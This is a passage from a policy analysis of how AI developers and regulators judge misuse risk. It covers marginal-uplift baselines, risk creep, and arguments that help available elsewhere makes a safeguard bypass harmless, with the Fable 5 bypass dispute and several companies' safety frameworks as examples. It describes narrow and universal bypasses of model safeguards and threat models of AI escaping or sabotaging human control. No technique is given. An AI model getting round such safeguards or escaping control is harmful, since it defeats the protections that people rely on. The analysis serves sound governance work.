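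A supporter of the test could reply that a model responds to a particular person's request. The MLCommons researchers chose requests with a clear harmful aim. A model that complies with one is more like a shop assistant who advises a customer after hearing that he plans to poison someone than like a book on a shelf. This is a good reason to want models to refuse such requests, even if the same help is available elsewhere. The reason is weaker in cybersecurity, where requests often state no aim. A supporter might add that a model can tailor its advice and correct a user's mistakes, which a textbook cannot, but this argument appeals to the marginal-uplift standard because it is about what the model adds.

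A risk ceiling is hard to apply because nobody can yet estimate a model's total risk with much confidence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that dangers interact, and that there is no agreed way to add up harms as different as financial losses and damage to public trust. It also isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley researchers recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds that leave a margin of safety. For instance, a developer running an uplift study could require the upper end of the estimated range, not only the average, to be below the limit. The researchers also consider a novice who learns about weapons of mass destruction from a model. The risk might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but without a reliable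 estimate of that chance, they prefer a conservative threshold.

The best justification for an output test may be that it is a cautious substitute for a ceiling that nobody knows how to calculate. This caution makes most sense when the harm would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and is less compelling for many cyberattacks. The Berkeley researchers suggest that an earlier firm line may be appropriate for weapons of mass destruction, because new physical defences often take more time and money than software patches.

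Anthropic raised a more practical objection in its statement of 12 June, during the Fable 5 dispute. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, and argued that if one such bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the claim about safeguards well, since they found even universal bypasses. Anthropic's conclusion follows if any model that fails an output test must be withdrawn from the market.

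Some people might accept that conclusion and reason that if no developer can make a dangerous product safe, perhaps none should sell it. Anthropic also says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. But people who hold this view need to show that the models are dangerous enough to justify giving up their benefits, including those to defenders, and the existence of a narrow bypass is not enough to show this.

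A more persuasive reply is that failing the test need not lead to a recall. Regulators could instead give the developer a deadline to repair the safeguard, and order a recall only if it cannot or will not. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, although the model could still fail a test that allowed no exceptions, because the new classifier misses a few cases. Each repair may also cause more false alarms, as that one did, so repeated repairs could make a model much less useful for legitimate work.

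A risk ceiling avoids most of Anthropic's objection because it tolerates some failures, as aviation does. A narrow bypass would justify a recall only if it raised the total risk above the limit. But a ceiling could still block every release if attackers' existing tools had already pushed the risk above it. Nobody can tell whether they have without an agreed figure for C.

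## Judging by added capability, and the choice of baseline

The marginal-uplift standard requires a baseline, though not a ceiling on total risk. An attacker who loses access to Claude Fable 5 may still have a search engine, last year's models or a rival's newest model, and the evaluator's choice of baseline from among these can determine the result before anyone runs a test.

### A framework from the debate over open models

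The standard entered AI policy largely through a dispute about open-weight models. Researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, and others answered that the information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible.

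"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. One of its worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here the attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
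2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same detection tools on their own software, and pay outsiders to report what they find.
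4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had managed to automate vulnerability detection with open models. Dark-web sellers advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Language models can extend the reach of fuzzing tools and help explain what a piece of malware does, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
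6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their lead in detection tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between the two sides.

They concluded that open models added little risk in this area. Applying the framework does not always excuse a release, however, because they reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, sexual images of people made without their consent. Users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, non-experts could run the adapted models, and several real cases had already caused harm.

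The cyber verdict has held up poorly, since about two years later Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws that experts had missed. Mythos is a closed model, so it does not contradict what Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open models in 2024, but it makes their assumption of a stable balance much harder to defend. Any finding of low marginal risk can become outdated in this way, but later readers can at least use the sixth step to see what to recheck.

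Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of open models, each about a different threat. Six of the seven were incomplete, and most did not clearly assess what the models added. They wrote that an incomplete study cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk, though it isn't necessarily wrong. They thought the debate had been so contentious partly because researchers had examined different steps and made different assumptions. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

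The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. They include no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits, and they cover only threats that people have already identified. They also don't specify which baseline to use.

### One bypass, six baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A bypass gives attackers full use of a model's cyber abilities. A moderately skilled attacker has a month to find a usable flaw in one company's software and succeeds 15% of the time with the model. The largest acceptable increase over the baseline is 2 percentage points.

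| What the attacker has without the model | Chance of success | Increase from the bypass | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own skill only | 1% | 14 points | fails |
| The internet and ordinary security tools | 5% | 10 points | fails |
| AI models from 2023 | 6% | 9 points | fails |
| The best open-weight model | 12% | 3 points | fails |
| The developer's previous model | 14% | 1 point | passes |
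| A rival's newest model | 15% | 0 points | passes |

Hardly anyone attacks a company without tools, so the first row is better evidence of the model's skill than of its danger. The second row is closer to the situation criminals were in before chatbots. The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that uplift studies on cyberattacks and weapons typically compare a model with internet searches.

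The last three rows describe what attackers can use today, but some of these alternatives are more dependable than others. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, but a developer can withdraw its previous model or improve that model's safeguards, and a rival can do the same with its own. Attackers must also get past any safeguards on the rival's model, so the fair comparison is with that model as attackers can use it, which may be much weaker than the version its developer tests internally.

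The verdict also depends on who is attacking, so a baseline has to specify the attacker as well as the tools available. A model might raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 15% but add only one percentage point for an intelligence service that already succeeds 60% of the time.

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic compared the model with its own older models and with rivals' models, and found no difference on the tasks it retested. A comparison with the internet would have given a mixed result, because attackers could look up the publicly catalogued flaws but not the ones Amazon's researchers had planted in new code. Anthropic published no comparison with the AI of 2023, although the Frontier Model Forum reports that the company's 2025 framework used a fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account.

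The initial assessment and the June test are consistent, because the first measures how dangerous the underlying model is and the second measured what one bypass had changed. But a claim that the added risk is negligible means little unless the developer states the baseline.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The distinction between pre-AI baselines, which exclude modern AI, and post-AI baselines, which include it, comes from Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only 2023-level technology, so the label is slightly imprecise, because ChatGPT was already widely used that year. The first three rows of the table are pre-AI in this sense. The other three include modern AI, though a strict post-AI baseline would use the rival's model, because it is the most dangerous of the three.

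Chen and Alaga's review of developers' safety policies found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they were using. In the example above, "no significant uplift" could therefore mean an increase of 10 points or none. Two companies could make the same claim about models with very different effects.

A developer that chooses a post-AI baseline must still decide which models to include in it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends marginal thresholds for cyberattacks, where AI worsens an existing problem, but says it is unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own models or only its competitors'. It is also unclear whether to count models that competitors are expected to release. If companies count them, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

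A pre-AI baseline avoids these questions, but researchers can no longer observe the world it describes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has to reconstruct it by estimating every risk factor in each scenario. In one scenario, criminals break into a small business through internet-facing software, then steal its data and lock its files.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the added harm from one type of attack as a subtraction:

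Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The total is the sum of the results for all types of attack.

The baseline for a world without AI is an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure may already include some crime committed with AI's help. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If AI increased the number of attempts by 2% and changed nothing else, the added harm would be $10 billion a year on the central estimate, $2 billion at the bottom of the range and $20 billion at the top.

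This weakens one of the practical arguments for the marginal standard, Williams and colleagues' claim that comparisons can be meaningful even when the totals are uncertain. The claim holds for the ratio, which is 2% whatever the baseline. But the standard needs the difference, and an error in the baseline makes the difference wrong by the same proportion.

### How small increases add up

With a post-AI baseline, every new release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If ten releases each raise the chance of a serious attack by 1.5 percentage points over the level set by earlier models, all ten pass a tolerance of 2 points per release, but together they raise the risk by 15 points. With a baseline fixed before the first release, the second would fail because it brings the total increase to 3 points.

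More generally, a moving baseline allows the risk to rise by as much as n × T after n releases, where T is the tolerance and n has no limit. The Berkeley researchers warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. If the tolerance is fixed in percentage points, the risk grows at most linearly with the number of releases, so it could grow exponentially over time only if releases kept getting more frequent. A tolerance that scaled with the existing risk would be worse. If each release could raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, ten releases could multiply a low starting risk by 2.6, and thirty could multiply it by 17.

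The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern "risk creep" and warns that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The warning has some credibility because it comes from an industry body whose members use marginal assessments.

Drift isn't inevitable. If defenders improved enough between releases to take away 1.5 points each time, the ten releases would leave the risk where it began, and it would have been right to approve them under a moving baseline. But a test that measures only the latest increase gives the same result whether or not defenders have kept up.

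The marginal standard can also fail without a long series of releases. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example involving AI systems that escape human control. It imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone and only a 10% chance of making that system safe enough. The first such system built determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, and would still be about 86% if one developer dropped out.

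Each developer could therefore say truthfully that its own participation adds only 3 points. The same can happen with misuse when several models offer attackers equivalent help, so removing any one of them changes little. Comparing all three developers with a world that has none of them shows the whole 89 points, but no single developer's marginal assessment does.

### Fixed years, budgets and double reporting

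One remedy for drift is to fix the baseline in a particular year. Another is to set a cumulative budget that limits the sum of all the increases. The table shows how the ten releases would fare with a tolerance of 2 points or a budget of 5, if developers went ahead with every release regardless of the result.

| Release | Increase since the last release | Increase since the start | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline | Cumulative budget |
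|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | passes | passes | passes |
| Second | 1.5 points | 3 points | passes | fails | passes |
| Third | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | passes | fails | passes |
| Fourth | 1.5 points | 6 points | passes | fails | fails |
| Tenth | 1.5 points | 15 points | passes | fails | fails |

Freezing R0 at its 2023 value makes the limit R0 + T a constant, like the ceiling C, so the marginal standard becomes an absolute one and has the same problems. The Frontier Model Forum says an absolute standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide standards. A frozen baseline also ignores changes unrelated to AI, so a model could fail because a new way of laundering ransom payments had made extortion more profitable.

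A developer could answer that last objection by using today's world without AI as the baseline, instead of the actual world of 2023. The baseline would then rise when crime increased for other reasons, but not when a rival released a dangerous model. This is the more sensible pre-AI baseline, although researchers have to estimate it rather than look it up in old records.

A budget is calculated in the same way as a fixed baseline with a larger tolerance, but it is hard to decide whose releases count toward it. Ten companies that each kept to a private budget of 5 points could together raise the risk by 50 points. A shared budget would need a regulator or an agreement to divide it, and giving it to whoever released first would encourage companies to rush.

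The least demanding option is to report both the increase since the last model and the increase since the start. The first helps show what blocking a release would achieve, and the second shows how far the risk has already risen. In the example, the report on the tenth release would give both 1.5 points and 15 points. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. Disclosure alone would not stop the tenth release, and developers can't act on the last recommendation without some idea of what total is unacceptable. But reporting both figures would make drift hard to miss, and a developer could start doing it without waiting for anyone else.

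### The transport rule

The European transport rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Its baseline moves, but the permitted risk can't creep up over successive systems because the rule allows no increase at any step. If one generation turns out safer than the last, the next has to match it.

GAMAB, the transport rule, is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. A new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new model usually adds to the models attackers already have. GAMAB also compares a new system with the state of the art in safety, while a post-AI baseline compares a new model with the most dangerous models available.

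Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 resembled GAMAB in that it compared the model's risks with those of models already on the market. It said that safeguards brought the risks down to that level, which amounts to a tolerance of about zero for added risk. Under such a rule, developers could still release models with stronger cyber abilities if safeguards kept the extra ability from attackers. However, the baseline would depend on the most dangerous model that any developer had chosen to sell.

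Williams and colleagues mention a closer parallel in research on dangerous viruses. The added risk from one more laboratory may seem fairly low if several already work with the same virus, while work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

### Baselines in company policies and Californian law

The wording of a company's threshold can determine which baseline applies. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, Amazon sets Critical Capability Thresholds and considers whether a model offers material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include other AI models. If it does, the baseline is post-AI and rises with every release. If it means search engines and ordinary hacking software,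 the baseline is pre-AI. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass. On the tasks that Anthropic retested, the bypass's uplift would have been zero if other AI models counted as existing tools.

Microsoft defined its baseline more clearly. Under its framework of February 2025, it considered a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, expressly including open-weight models. The baseline therefore includes existing AI, but is tied to models that nobody can withdraw. Microsoft has since issued a second version of the framework.

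Meta's earlier framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. This rule was very lenient when several companies had similar models, because if two models could each help an attacker cause the same disaster, neither uniquely enabled it and both could stay below the threshold. Meta announced a replacement on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

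A model can contribute substantially even if others could do the same, so the new wording is stricter on this point. But Meta still defines some thresholds by uplift, and it tracks each model against a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'. It uses this class to anticipate risks and give context in its published reports. The new framework also changes what happens at the critical threshold. The old one said Meta would stop development if it could not mitigate the risk, while the corresponding sentence now refers to measures listed in a table.

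Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three other developers. Google DeepMind's threshold uses a pre-AI baseline, a world without generative AI. OpenAI's two thresholds specify no baseline and depend on what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold in its February 2026 version, four months before the Fable 5 dispute.

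A company can change the baseline in its policy by revising the policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. Zhu used an AI system for much of the coding, and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. A developer that changed its baseline from "2023" to "currently available" without announcing it would fit this pattern.

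California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, puts a baseline into law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model).

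The last condition makes the baseline pre-AI. A developer could rely on the exclusion by pointing to a textbook or a public database of software flaws, but not by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 would not have qualified. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would do little for a developer whose model had carried out an attack itself. In its proposal for regulating developers, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. If lawmakers adopted the exclusion along with the definition, developers could not use the availability of the same information from other AI models as an excuse.

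## Whether help available elsewhere makes a bypass harmless

Anthropic made an availability argument when it showed that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The argument is that access adds little risk because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If another source supplies everything the bypass supplies, R1 equals R0 and there is no objection to the bypass under the marginal-uplift standard.

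Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Another source gives attackers the same help.
2. Attackers know about that source.
3. They can switch to it at little cost.
4. The two sources together help attackers no more than one does alone.

If all four hold, closing the bypass changes nothing. In their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, Williams and colleagues examined the closely related question of whether a developer can weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without adding to the danger of misuse. They questioned whether attackers would know about the rival's model or find it easy to switch. They also thought attackers would probably get more help from using both models than from using one alone.

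### Testing the premises

"The same help" has to mean help that attackers can get, so a developer needs to know both what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Both are hard to establish from outside, because a rival's published test results may be incomplete, hard to compare or flattering, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure may lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate those of other companies.

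A single bypass is easier to check than a whole model because the developer can send the same requests to other models and compare the answers. The result holds only for the tasks the developer tests.

Attackers may also not know that an equally helpful model exists, and might choose a famous model over a more capable one they have never heard of. If the famous model's developer then weakens its safeguards, these attackers become more likely to succeed, even though better help was already available. A developer that publishes a list of equally helpful models, as Anthropic did, also shows attackers where to find help. This hardly matters for the routine tasks in Amazon's report, but it would be a reason to make the argument privately if the help were more dangerous.

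Moving from one chat service to another takes minutes, while moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. For the flaws in Amazon's report, users of Fable 5 did not have to switch, since Opus 4.8 answers Fable 5's blocked requests.

An invented example shows how much these two premises matter. Suppose that closing a bypass shuts out 100 would-be attackers, and that a rival's model offers identical help. If 80 of them know about the rival's model and 90% of those 80 switch to it, 72 carry on and 28 give up. In general, if a is the share of attackers who know about the alternative and s is the share of that group who switch, closing the bypass stops a fraction 1 − (a × s) of the attackers. It stops nobody only if both shares are 100%. Those who give up are probably less skilled and less determined, so the argument that outside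 help makes a bypass harmless is stronger for intelligence services than for novices.

The premise about combining sources fails when two models have different strengths, because an attacker may do better with both than with either alone. Closing off one model then reduces what the attacker can do, even if the other is just as capable overall. This is less of a concern for a narrow bypass that produces one finished piece of work, because an attacker gains nothing from a second copy.

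A developer can concede some of this and still argue that closing the bypass would achieve little. This weaker claim is often enough to justify leaving the bypass open, because closing it also has drawbacks, including false alarms for legitimate users. But supporting the claim requires an estimate of how many attackers would give up if the bypass were closed, and showing that another model can do the same task doesn't provide one.

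The argument also applies only to people who are looking for help with a crime and can get it elsewhere. Harm to a model's own users is different, because someone who follows one chatbot's dangerous advice might not have heard the same advice from another. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and damage to mental health, which are likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

### When either of two models is enough

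Suppose an attacker needs help from a model, and either model A or model B would be enough. Each has a bypass that its developer could close.

| Bypass in model A | Bypass in model B | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Succeeds |
| Closed | Open | Succeeds |
| Open | Closed | Succeeds |
| Closed | Closed | Fails |

While both bypasses are open, the attack is overdetermined, because either one is sufficient for it. Each developer can truthfully say that closing its own bypass would change nothing, even though closing both would prevent the attack. Adding up the developers' separate assessments therefore gives a marginal risk of zero, when the marginal risk of the pair is the whole attack.

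Even for a single developer, closing A's bypass changes nothing only if B's stays open. If there is a 30% chance that B's developer will close its bypass, closing A's has a 30% chance of preventing later attacks. Once A's bypass is closed, B's developer also can no longer argue that its own is harmless because the same help is available from A.

Whether the developers will close both depends on what an attack costs them. Suppose a repair costs each developer 1 unit, and a successful attack costs each of them 3 in lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that expects the other to make the repair gains by doing the same, since it spends 1 to save 3. If it expects the other to do nothing, it would waste its money by making the repair. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the others can be relied on to cooperate too. If an attack cost each developer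 only half a unit, with the victims bearing the rest, neither would have a financial reason to make the repair, however much it trusted the other, unless a regulator or a court supplied one.

Cooperation also gets harder as the number of sources grows. The handful of companies that make the strongest models could conceivably agree to block an ability that only those models have, but they could not block one that people already have in downloaded open-weight models. The demonstration in the Fable 5 dispute is an intermediate case, because eight other models produced it but only three companies made those models. The three companies might have been able to block it together, though this would also have taken useful help away from defenders.

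### The asbestos mines

Courts have long dealt with overdetermined harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works at five companies' asbestos mines over his career, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can argue that its own failure made no difference, because the other four would have made him ill anyway. At least four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the disease.

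The usual legal test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Applied strictly, it excuses all five mining companies. Another standard example is a house that burns down when two separately lit fires reach it together, each large enough to destroy it alone. Since it would be strange to conclude that nobody caused the loss, some legal systems set the but-for test aside when each contribution was enough to cause the harm alone, or when the contributions together were more than enough. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable.

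This kind of liability also helps with the incentive problem. Mines have no financial reason to buy masks if none of them has to pay, but making every mine pay gives each one a reason to protect its workers, whatever the others do.

It is less certain how a court would treat an AI developer. A mine exposes its workers to harm directly, whereas a criminal has to choose to misuse a model, and courts may give that choice a lot of weight. Williams and colleagues think liability is a real risk for AI companies but don't attempt a full legal analysis. They suggest the case could be particularly strong against a company that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own. Such a company would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

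The law on past harm also concerns a different question from the availability argument. Even if a developer is right that closing its bypass would not have prevented an attack, it may still deserve some of the blame for helping the attacker.

### Krueger's case against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to marginal risk as a concept in AI policy. He is mainly concerned with catastrophe from developing advanced AI, where the stakes are much higher than in most bypasses, but several of his arguments apply to both.

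Krueger's moral argument is that other people's recklessness is rarely an excuse for putting lives at risk. He imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learned that another laboratory was equally careless, he thinks their conduct would obviously still be unacceptable.

He is right about the laboratory, but the marginal standard leads to the same conclusion. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic starting in a given month is 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would on its own. Williams and colleagues offer a similar comparison with an airline that asks to lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. Any deaths it caused would also add to the total. The availability argument has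 force only when one source of harm makes another redundant, which is not the case in either comparison.

Krueger also argues that marginal reasoning undermines cooperation. If developers are collectively creating an unacceptable danger, they should agree to stop, and a rule that lets each one excuse itself by pointing to the others makes agreement less likely. The table of two bypasses supports this argument, since both developers can pass a marginal test indefinitely while the attack they could prevent together remains possible.

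Krueger's argument from the number of developers was less successful. He reasoned that because there are between three and ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much.

A critic answered with the example of the three developers who might each build a system capable of killing everyone. Each has a 20% chance of never building one, and the first system built has a 90% chance of being unsafe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which gives:

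| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A third of the total would be about 30 points, but the third developer adds fewer than 3. Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his original estimate also failed to account for correlated risks. Developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be dangerous, the others probably are as well.

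The correction lowers the marginal figure but hardly makes marginal reasoning more reassuring, because the total is as high as before. The critic called the scenario terrible and agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination.

Another reply was that people who work on advanced AI for safety reasons don't rely on marginal risk in this sense, but think their involvement makes a good outcome more likely. Krueger answered that he was criticising institutions' use of the concept, not individuals' motives. The same distinction matters for bypasses. A security team with ten reports can sensibly ask which repairs would stop the most attacks. It is much riskier to write that question into a policy that lets every company do less whenever another does less.

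### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard and the rest weaken their safeguards to stay competitive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three of the most important policies, attach different conditions to the comparison with help available elsewhere.

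| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals' models can affect | How strong its safeguards must be | Whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable | Whether to proceed when risk across the industry is high |
| Must it disclose the comparison? | It must announce any adjustment | No specific duty | Yes, in a published risk report |
| Must its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's? | Yes | No | No |
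| Who decides? | Company leadership | An internal governance body | The board and a separate trust, if the comparison plays a major role |

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and share information showing that they remain more protective than the rival's.

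That last condition limits a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with most companies at 8 and a careless one releasing a model at 2, OpenAI could not go down to 2, but it could go most of the way there if it thought the added risk was small. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

OpenAI uses a different baseline to decide which dangers to track. It looks for severe harms that people could not already cause with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example. A rival's release therefore doesn't remove a danger from OpenAI's list, but it can reduce the protection needed against that danger.

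OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the highest cyber threshold. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had promised to revise the framework. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was delaying its largest planned run of that kind while it tested its safeguards. These measures followed a security incident at OpenAI and concerned the dangers of training, so they provide little evidence about bypasses, but they do show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down despite the competition.

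Google DeepMind's wording is looser. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This is nearly the simplest form of the availability argument, and DeepMind states no requirement to check whether attackers know about the other models or would gain from combining them.

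Google DeepMind leaves this factor out of the corresponding list for the danger that a model accelerates AI research or escapes human control. The omission makes sense, because a second uncontrolled system adds danger even if one already exists. For security against model theft, however, the company allows comparisons with others for both kinds of danger. The February 2025 version of its framework went further, saying that whether the company adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025.

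Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this clause and also described the policy as a commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels.

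Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections by itself. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

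The old clause let Anthropic lower a requirement when a rival behaved badly. That clause is now unnecessary because Anthropic no longer promises to meet the strictest requirements on its own. In exchange, it has agreed to disclose more. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies proceeding partly with a marginal argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

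An appendix to the policy contains three commitments about competitors, and these push standards up:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
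- If any competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, so the first two commitments would not apply to an ordinary cyber bypass. They also do not require a delay if Anthropic has no clear lead and just one competitor with such a model is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

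Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Its table of dangers covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage human control, and automated research, but it still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 the month before therefore did not clearly need the board's approval, even though it relied on marginal uplift.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the new version's added transparency and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the accompanying disclosure.

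### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, accepts a narrow version of the availability argument. Its Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models from theft, but exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can already download. The comparison is with an open-weight model, so it doesn't depend on a rival's safeguards, which the rival could later improve. The exemption could be too broad if a model that is inferior overall has a dangerous capability that the downloadable model lacks.

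Commitment 5 covers safety measures, including safeguards against misuse. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may compare themselves with competitors under this commitment. A developer therefore could not safely rely on the code to excuse a bypass by pointing to a rival's hosted model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European code and California's law, has three tiers of cyber risk. The lowest includes models whose help is equivalent to that of publicly available resources. The tier's description does not specify whether those resources include other AI models. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" is ambiguous in the same way.

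### Foreign availability in US export law

American export law has an official procedure for judging the availability argument. It appears in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, under the name "foreign availability". An exporter can give the Commerce Department evidence that a national-security control on a product is pointless because foreign buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. To accept the claim, the department has to find that:

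- a product of comparable quality exists
- it comes from a source outside the United States
- it is in fact available to the country in question
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

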